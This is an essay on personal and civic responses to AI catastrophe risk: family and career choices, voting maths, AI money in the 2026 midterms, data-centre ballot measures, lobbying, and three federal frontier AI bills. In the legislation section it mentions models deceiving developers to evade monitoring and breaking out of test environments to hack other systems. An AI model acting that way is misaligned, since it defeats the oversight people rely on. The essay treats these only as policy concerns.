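Having a child gives a parent more to lose in an AI catastrophe, without changing the chance of one. On Hubinger's figure, a child born this year would have about a 10% chance of dying in a catastrophe before age ten. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and people still had them. This shows that people have not usually thought a serious risk of early death makes a child's life not worth starting, though it doesn't settle what anyone should do now, because those parents had much less choice. A couple who would be glad of ten years with a child, and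 who think the child would be glad of them too, may reasonably go ahead at 10%. Others may find the thought of that loss unbearable, and no estimate of the risk can show that they are wrong.

People can also delay having a child, but what they risk by waiting depends on their age. A woman of 28 can wait five years to see whether the danger from AI grows or passes, but a woman of 40 who waits that long may never have a child, so the same news about AI would be much less useful to her.

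Long training resembles a pension, because most of the reward comes late. Suppose a student is about to begin ten years of medical training. A 10% chance of catastrophe in those years reduces her expected reward by a tenth. A 40% chance that AI will have halved doctors' pay by the time she finishes reduces it by a fifth. In this example the student should worry more about the job market than about catastrophe, and she should give some weight to whether she would enjoy the training itself.

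The easiest plans to change are those that people can carry out sooner at no extra cost. Suppose a man means to take his mother to the village where she was born within the next fifteen years. If the trip would cost the same this year, he gives up little by going now. He also avoids the risk that she becomes too ill to travel while they wait, which is more likely to prevent the trip than an AI catastrophe.

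### False security and false alarms

Preparing for a blackout might make people feel safe from AI in general. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and judged how complete it was. People who saw a version with half the causes deleted rated it about as complete as the full one, and professional mechanics were about as insensitive to the gaps. A leaflet that lists only survivable emergencies could similarly mislead readers, who may not notice which disasters are missing.

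This is a reason for leaflets to say plainly that a week's supplies are meant to last until help arrives, and that they offer no protection against an AI system that people can't stop. Dropping the advice to keep a kit would be worse, because people might still need one in a blackout.

Acting on a disputed estimate can also be expensive. Suppose the woman of 35 stops saving $5,000 a year for ten years because she expects to die. If she is wrong, she will have had an extra $50,000 to spend by 45, but at 65 she will have about $167,000 less. She also has reason to be wary of her own certainty. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common, surely an easier task than forecasting AI, and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 or more, they were wrong about one time in eight.

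She still has reason to consider the estimate before the experts agree, because ignoring it means planning as if the risk were zero, which is also a disputed figure. She can change her plans in proportion to the risk, starting with the changes she would regret least. If LeCun turns out to be right, she will have lost very little by saving 18% of her income instead of 20% and visiting her sister this year.

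## Voting for candidates and on ballot measures

Voting, unlike saving a little less for old age, could change the chance of an AI catastrophe, because the winners write the laws for frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them). Voting takes an hour or so, and nearly every adult citizen can do it. But one vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, which almost never happens in a large election.

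### What one vote can be expected to do

The standard calculation multiplies a voter's pivotal probability, here the chance that her vote decides the election, by what depends on the result:

Expected effect of one vote = pivotal probability × difference between the outcomes

A voter can use a forecast to roughly estimate her chance of deciding a race. Suppose 300,000 people vote for a seat in the House of Representatives, and a forecaster expects one candidate to get between 45% and 55% of the vote, with every total in that range equally likely. The range contains 30,000 possible totals and only one is a tie, so a voter has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of deciding the race. If the seat is safe and the result has only a 1% chance of falling in that range, her chance drops to about 1 in 3 million.

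One vote decides a presidential election only if it breaks a tie in the voter's state and that state decides the presidency. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated both chances from polls taken shortly before the 2008 election. They put the average American voter's chance of deciding the election at about 1 in 60 million. In a few close states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was nearer 1 in 10 million.

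Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and one candidate would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely than the other would. Electing the safer candidate would save 330,000 lives on average. An average voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, so her vote for that candidate would save 0.0055 lives on average.

Whether voting is worth an hour of her time depends on whose lives she counts. If she counts only her own, her vote has about a 1 in 60 billion chance of saving it, which is too small to justify the hour. If she counts every American's, her vote saves an expected 0.0055 lives. That is worth $1,100 even at $200,000 per life, the value at which a repair at the EPA's radon threshold breaks even. Counting the rest of the world as well would multiply the result by about 25.

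A member of the House has much less power than a president. Suppose one seat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether Congress passes a law that would lower the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. The table compares the votes.

| Election | Chance that one vote decides it | Lives saved per vote, on average |
|---|---|---|
| President in 2008, average voter | 1 in 60 million | 0.0055 |
| President in 2008, voter in New Mexico | 1 in 10 million | 0.033 |
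| House, close race | 1 in 30,000 | 0.011 |
| House, safe seat | 1 in 3 million | 0.00011 |

Recounts and lawsuits after close elections barely change the chance that one vote affects the outcome, although people sometimes object that they keep any single vote from deciding an election. Suppose any result within a zone of 1,000 votes would go to court. The election is about 1,000 times as likely to land in that zone as on one exact total, but an extra vote there improves a candidate's chances by only about a thousandth.

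### Which candidate is safer?

The weak point of the calculation is the assumed 0.1 percentage points, which voters can't look up. They may not even know which candidate would lower the risk. Strict rules for American developers might give them time to make their models safe, or might let a less careful foreign company take the lead. A national law could replace weak state laws with strong rules, or strong state laws with weak rules.

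Suppose she is 60% confident that candidate A is safer by 0.1 percentage points and 40% confident that B is safer by the same amount. In a presidential election, her vote for A then saves an average of 0.6 × 0.0055 − 0.4 × 0.0055 = 0.0011 lives. If she were evenly divided, her vote would save no lives on average, however terrible the catastrophe.

Learning for certain which candidate is safer would raise the value of her vote from 0.0011 lives to 0.0055, so the information is worth 0.0044 lives, four times the vote's original value. A message that convinced her AI was twice as dangerous as she had thought might double the stakes, but it would leave her just as unsure whom to choose.

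Even good information about the candidates doesn't help her choose if it wouldn't change her vote. Someone who prefers B on health care by more than any plausible difference over AI will vote for B whatever she learns. A vote also can affect only the danger that remains after the winners have acted. Christiano's estimate of roughly 10% covers the coming year, but the members of Congress elected in November 2026 take their seats in January and would need time to pass anything. If half the risk comes before a law could take effect, the figures in the table halve.

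### What candidates said about AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races.

Much of the campaign talk about AI concerned data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included strong opposition to data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News exit polls (2026) showed that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won.

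These positions reveal little about a candidate's views on AI catastrophe. A governor could refuse every new data centre in the state and still have no view on whether anyone should test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a discussion a week after the election in which the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that liability law would be inadequate for the existential risk from AI. He pointed to testing before release and incident reporting as further safeguards. A voter worried about catastrophe needed to know where both candidates stood on measures like these.

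Party labels didn't settle the choice for voters concerned about AI either. In a July survey by Pew Research Center, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI. In an exit poll that Hart Research ran for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on data centres (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Opinion may have moved in the two months between the last two polls, and Climate Power had an interest in the result. The questions also differed, and a voter can trust Democrats to keep a data centre out of her town without trusting them to regulate AI models.

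Newsweek published an AI Policy Scorecard that assessed lawmakers' positions before the election, and this information could have changed a vote. But a scorecard of lawmakers is less useful for judging a challenger who has never held office, and voters have to compare the challenger with the incumbent.

### What the campaign money revealed

A voter could also look at who paid for the advertisements. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and the two main networks had different goals.

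Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

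The table lists some of the races they and smaller groups spent money on. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), by Stan's count | Graham lost |
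| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
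| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

More than a quarter of all the money went to the New York primary, though it may have offered voters only a small difference on AI. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters there rejected AI regulation. A voter choosing between them on AI alone would have had to compare their records and plans closely.

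Voters in North Carolina's 1st District had a clearer signal. The network that wants light regulation had backed Buckhout, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists pushing for stronger rules, then spent money to defeat her. A voter who wanted strong rules could reasonably infer that Buckhout's Democratic opponent, Don Davis, was the better choice. Colorado's 8th District was similar. The winner, Manny Rutinel, had also received $977,000 in primary support from a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation.

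Few general-election voters had such a clear clue. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Donors can use money in a safe seat to reward a friendly politician, but a voter there has almost no chance of deciding the result. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt. Far fewer people vote in a primary, so each vote has a better chance of deciding it.

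The results are weak evidence of what the public wants from AI policy. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Marques, whom it had supported, lost too. Most Republicans backed by either side lost, in a year when Republicans were losing generally.

High win rates can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Its spokesman boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

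### How much AI affected people's votes

Large majorities of Americans want the government to act on AI. Eight in ten think it should prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to the AP-NORC survey in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

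These polls measure which side people take. Politicians also care about salience, meaning how important people consider an issue compared with others, because a voter who agrees with a proposal but votes on petrol prices gives them little reason to support it. The post-election evidence on salience seems contradictory. At the panel Mills covered, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "the bottom option", with 1% saying it had driven their vote. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

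The difference comes mostly from the questions. A voter can call data centres, inflation, health care and the Iran war all major factors in her vote, but if she has to name the one thing that drove it, she will probably name something other than data centres. CBS notes that data centres were not the most crucial issue. In an October NBC News poll, discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.

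In a poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Gallup's late-October survey also found the economy in the lead, followed by health care and the Iran war (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

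Even Cygnal's 1% may overstate the share of people who vote because of catastrophe risk, since people can also vote on AI because of jobs or electricity bills. But small groups can matter in close races. In a district with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people. If they favour one candidate by two to one, that candidate gains a net 1,000 votes, enough to win a race they would otherwise lose by less than a third of a percentage point. Unlike a candidate who is twenty points ahead, a candidate in a race that close has a reason to find out what those 3,000 people want.

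The public also seems to want action on AI from politicians it chose for other reasons. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A winner could please these voters by regulating AI.

Campaigning on data centres may not have helped candidates much. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard for anyone to stand out. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the issue. Either way, when both candidates oppose data centres, the issue gives a voter no reason to prefer one of them.

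### The data-centre ballot measures

On the same day, voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the restrictive side won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the results. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida) and twelve partial bans, some of which applied only to large sites. Three places in Maine adopted six-month pauses. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on very large projects, including any that would draw over 20 megawatts of power or cover over 50 acres.

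Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centres among other developments. The restrictive side also won in the six places that voted earlier in the year. Nine of the 41 November measures were non-binding, so officials can ignore those results.

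Voters know more exactly what they are voting for in a ballot measure than in an election for a candidate. A member of Congress may change her mind or never get the chance to vote on AI, while a vote to ban large data centres is a vote for that specific policy. Small electorates also give each voter more influence. In a town where 3,000 people vote and every result between 45% and 55% is equally likely, one vote has about a 1 in 300 chance of deciding the measure.

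Besides voting, residents can petition to put measures on the ballot. Of the 38 measures scheduled as of September, 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Someone who collects the last hundred signatures for a petition may decide whether a vote happens. Some residents have also tried to recall local officials over data-centre decisions.

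### Local reasons and wider effects

People had many reasons to vote against data centres that were unrelated to AI escaping human control. Reason identifies higher electricity prices as voters' main concern. Mills's panel also mentioned water and the environment, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Opposition came from both parties, and most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed having a data centre in their area, though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

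If a ban prevents the training of a dangerous model, it does so whether voters were afraid of extinction or higher water bills. But their reasons do affect how long the opposition would last. A developer could recycle its water, build its own power plant and cut local taxes, and many opponents would then have no objection left, even though the models trained there would be just as dangerous.

They also affect whether a message about catastrophe could change someone's vote. A woman who already opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill will vote against it whatever she hears about AI takeover. The message could matter to her neighbour, who wants the tax revenue and would vote yes unless the risk outweighed it, but the neighbour would need to know whether stopping this site would lower the risk at all.

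There is a reasonable case that refusing data centres would slow AI development. Developers need very large data centres to train frontier models and to run them for millions of users. When a town refuses one, the developer has to find other land with enough power, which may delay it by months. Many of the bans and pauses apply only above 25 megawatts, a threshold meant to target the largest sites. If enough places refuse, suitable sites become scarce and expensive, and safety researchers have more time before the next generation of models arrives.

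Local votes can also influence politicians elsewhere, including those who face no ballot measure of their own. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser on Mills's panel, said that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, grew more sceptical of data centres as Election Day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance, though he hadn't seen the governors' internal polling. The pivotal-probability calculation leaves out this effect, because a lopsided result that no single vote decided can still persuade a governor. Influencing politicians is also the only way a non-binding measure could have any effect.

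The argument against a local ban is that the data centre will just be built elsewhere. The ban applies only within the town, and Mamo pointed out that parts of the country want the investment. A company refused in Ohio can build in another state or country. Some countries may have weaker AI rules, and American voters would have no say over what happened there.

Local bans are also poorly targeted at frontier AI. Data centres also serve navigation apps and Netflix. Buchanan's firm explained this to its focus groups but didn't persuade many of them. A company short of computing power could prioritise its most advanced models and cut back on cheaper services, so frontier training might be the last thing to slow down. A ban treats careful and reckless developers alike, whereas a testing requirement would affect only models that failed the test.

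How much a local vote to block an AI data centre lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of the construction moves elsewhere. Suppose, generously, that building no more AI data centres in the United States would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, saving 3.3 million American lives on average, and that a site with a thousandth of the planned construction accounts for a thousandth of that benefit. Blocking the site would save 3,300 lives on average if nobody built a replacement, but 165 if 95% of the construction moved elsewhere.

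In the town with a close vote, each vote against the site would then save 165/300, or 0.55 lives, far more than a vote for president. In a town where the result had only a 1% chance of being that close, each vote would save 0.0055 lives, the same as an average vote for president. If the whole site moved elsewhere, the figure would be zero in both towns, or negative if the new site were more dangerous than the old one.

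It is too early to tell how much construction the November votes will displace. A statewide ban would at least stop developers from moving to the next county. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts throughout the state, but they missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures. Montminy reports that they now hope to put it on the ballot in November 2027, when the year covered by Christiano's estimate will be almost over.

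## Pressing for regulation between elections

Between elections, citizens can ask the politicians already in office to act on AI. This can work even where elections aren't close, because a representative with a large majority can still change her mind about a bill. To decide whether to make the effort and what to ask for, a citizen needs to know how far politicians respond to the public and which rules would make a catastrophe less likely.

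### What campaigners ask people to do

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026), who writes for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests seven projects for people who can't work on AI full time. The list begins with telling friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, posting about them on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. In *Take Action*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to shut down hazardous AI projects, mainly asks readers to talk to others about the issue. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on training the most powerful models, also organises protests and petitions.

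| Action | Who recommends it | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a representative | Wiblin, PauseAI | She votes differently or puts her name to a bill |
| Start or sign a petition | PauseAI | Signatures attract reporters and show officials that people care |
| Join a protest | PauseAI | A crowd shows that people care enough to turn up |
| Talk to others, in person or online | Wiblin, MIRI | More people treat AI as a top issue, and some of them take the other steps |

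Wiblin favors all this as a way to draw more public attention to AI, since most people already want it developed more carefully. If AI became one of the country's top two or three priorities, he argues, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which are made in a handful of factories and kept in buildings at known locations. He also thinks politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

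Wiblin suggests that a middle power could declare a national emergency over AI companies' use of AI to build better AI, and that other governments might follow. So a voter in a smaller country such as Portugal could also ask her government to make this declaration, though the US government might ignore it.

These views come from campaigners, who have reasons to think campaigning works. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, believes that the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that more money would help within weeks. Gates founded a campaign group, and most of the groups in the post wrote their own descriptions. Experiments on other issues provide better evidence.

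### Whether legislators respond to calls

*Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, estimates that calls from constituents made Michigan state legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Bergan and Cole chose at random which legislators would get the calls. They did this because people tend to call politicians who might agree with them, so a legislator who supports a bill after getting many calls may have planned to support it anyway.

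That is a large effect, but it comes from all the calls a legislator received, so each caller accounts for only part of it. It may also be smaller for an AI bill in Congress. Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do, and few industries have a reason to fight an anti-bullying bill.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a House seat, that one member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether Congress passes a law that would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Her vote for the law is then worth 330 American lives on average. The table shows what each call would be worth if calls worked as well as they did in Michigan, and if they worked much less well. The numbers of callers are made up.

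| Assumption | Change in her chance of voting yes | Callers | Lives saved per call, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As effective as in Michigan | 12 points | 50 | 0.79 |
| Much less effective | 1 point | 500 | 0.0066 |

Even the lower figure is slightly higher than the 0.0055 lives for an average vote for president, and a call takes ten minutes. The value of a call also doesn't depend on living in a competitive district. A member with a safe seat has less to fear from her constituents, but her vote in Congress counts as much as anyone's.

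As with a vote, all this assumes that the caller has picked the safer side.

Calls may work partly because they give legislators new information. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico, where the legislature met in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they report that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

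Members of Congress can already read national polls about AI, so they would probably learn little from another. They may know less about opinion in their own districts, and a survey of 500 people in one district could help fill that gap. Polls rarely show which constituents care enough to act, but calls from people who have taken the trouble to look up a bill could.

### Petitions, protests and conversations

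Most petitions get very little support. Of the 1.5 million Change.org petitions studied in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), only 28% reached ten signatures, and about the same share received a comment.

Change.org added an AI tool that drafted a petition from a short description of the cause, and users in the United States, Britain and Canada got it ten weeks before Australians did. To find out whether AI could help, Corpus and colleagues compared how petitions changed in the three countries over those weeks with how they changed in Australia. They estimate that over half of the petitions written with access to the tool used it.

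The tool added about 55 words to petitions, which had typically been 110 words long, and made their vocabulary more varied. Readers rated them better written and more persuasive. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74). The share that got a comment within a month fell by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was similar among people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards.

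The new petitions also resembled each other more. Before the tool, "stop" and "let" were common verbs in petition titles, and afterwards "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. A reader who has seen several petitions in the same style may pay less attention to the next one, though the experiment can't show that this is why signatures fell. It also measured only signatures and comments, not whether any official changed a policy.

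Letters to Congress may have the same problem. When a letter took an hour to write, sending one showed that the writer cared. A model can now produce a better letter in seconds, so a polished letter shows much less. Wiblin says representatives take contact seriously when it is personal and takes effort. If he is right, a visit or an awkward phone call should now be worth more compared with an elegant email. He also says somebody is paying for large numbers of automated social media posts against regulation, and he wants real people to answer them. Officials who know about the automated posts may also trust posts by real people less.

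*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam and colleagues, 2013) used the weather as something close to an experiment. It compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party's anti-tax rallies in April 2009 with places where it stayed dry. Fewer people turned up in the rain. The dry places went on to give Republicans more votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively. This suggests that the size of a protest can matter, but the Tea Party soon had candidates and a sympathetic party. A forty-person protest about AI without either might achieve much less.

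The value of a conversation depends on what the other person does next. If one conversation in twenty leads somebody to make a call she wouldn't otherwise have made, each is worth a twentieth of a call on average, plus whatever she passes on to others. A conversation that only persuades her to agree adds little, because most people already agree. MIRI advises people to prefer communication that reaches many listeners, such as a podcast heard by hundreds, and to build a large coalition across parties instead of a small and passionate one. It also warns against assuming that because "something must be done," any proposed action will do.

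### Whether average citizens influence policy at all

The experiments suggest that contact can move a legislator on a particular bill. But the best-known study covering many policies seems to show that ordinary Americans have almost no influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each proposed change, they recorded its support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, which interest groups took a side, and whether the government made the change within four years.

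Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the affluent and interest groups, both of which had large effects. Considered alone, middle-income opinion had seemed to predict policy quite well. The government made a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

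Other political scientists disputed this in print:

- Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people by a wide margin. The opinions of the two income groups are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects. Gilens published a rebuttal.
- Peter Enns pointed out the same year that the groups mostly rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. A government that followed only the middle would therefore make much the same policies as one that followed only the rich.
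- Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of these, and the middle on 47%.

These replies show that average citizens get what they want more often than the headline result suggests, but not that they get it because they want it, which was Gilens and Page's point. A child may always get her favourite meal without having any say over dinner, because it is her parents' favourite too.

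The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone wondering whether to call her representative. Gilens and Page measured what people told pollsters, and most of those people probably did nothing else about the policy. Calls could work even if their result is right, because a politician learns from a call that the caller will act on her opinion. The result is better evidence against relying on favourable polls. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. On that record, the eight in ten Americans who want the government to prioritise human control of AI can't count on it to do so.

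The interest groups are also divided over AI. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions against each other in the midterms. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he is glad the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". Public pressure may count for more when the powerful disagree, though Gilens and Page's main result doesn't test this. The companies that want regulation may want a version that burdens their competitors more than themselves.

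### The bills before Congress in December 2026

A caller also needs something to ask for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who would test the models and what the companies would have to do.

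| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release |
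| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Not directly | Not directly | The regulator could require them |

To choose among these, a citizen would have to judge where the danger arises. If she is mainly worried about criminals using a released model to make a virus, approval before release comes at the right moment. If she shares Christiano's fear of losing control, she also has to consider models a company runs only on its own computers. Approval before release wouldn't by itself stop a dangerous model there, but the SAFE draft's tests before internal use might. Hashim and colleagues add that the draft would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

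She would also have to judge who can test such models competently. Government evaluators who work inside a company can see more than outsiders, but they may grow friendly with the people they inspect, and the government has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Independent organisations might attract experts more easily, but they could be tempted to pass too many models if the companies chose and paid them, so she would need to check how each bill handles that risk.

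The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defined "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a model. The definition also covered a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone worried about takeover would want a definition like this, because a company could otherwise treat the deception as a technical fault of no concern to the government. According to the office's summary, this version set fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, and put the burden of justifying such an order on the government.

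Timing may matter more than any of this. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, ten months after the end of the year covered by Christiano's estimate. Someone who takes that estimate seriously should care more about the emergency power than about the rest of the bill.

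Citizens pressing for a bill also have to consider whether it can pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The alternatives included a "kill switch" bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bills that the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, so he will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

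A call in December can therefore do little to change a floor vote. Callers can ask their member to co-sponsor one of the bills in the new Congress, or to suggest changes to the SAFE draft. Beyer said in November that its sponsors were still seeking input from experts and safety leaders. Calls from Republicans' constituents may help the most, because Democrats can't override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

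### The case for stricter rules and the case against

The main argument for stricter rules is that the companies currently decide for themselves how much safety is enough, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. A company that delays a model for another month of testing bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy asks more modestly that developers show they have "done their homework" before wide use. A careful company might welcome such a law because it would also bind less careful competitors.

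Opponents worry that rules will slow useful work, including medical research and defences against AI-enabled attacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has resisted state rules on frontier AI because it worries they will discourage development. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), President Trump called in November 2025 for one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, and a month later signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A single standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but it would also remove stricter state rules, which may be the only binding ones in force while Congress argues.

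A bill can thus contain good safety rules and still leave people less safe. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) made this criticism of the Great American AI Act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If he was right, a citizen who learned in July that the bill was good for safety, and called to support it without hearing that it overrode state laws, was pressing for something harmful. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws alone.

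The fear of falling behind other countries, above all China, is harder to answer. A made-up example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an American company has a 90% chance of building the first superintelligence and a foreign company has a 10% chance. If the American company built it, the risk of catastrophe would be 10%; if the foreign one did, it would be 15%. The total risk is 10.5%. Now suppose strict rules halve the risk from the American company to 5% but slow American companies down.

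| Chance that a foreign company gets there first | Total risk with strict rules |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 6% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 55% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13% |

With these numbers, the rules reduce the risk unless they raise the foreign company's chance of winning above 55%. If foreign companies were no more dangerous than unregulated American ones, the rules couldn't raise the risk, however far American companies fell behind. So opponents need to show either that foreign developers are considerably more reckless or that the rules would do little to make American developers safer. They could also argue that a rival government controlling superintelligence would be terrible even if nobody died, which is a serious but separate worry.

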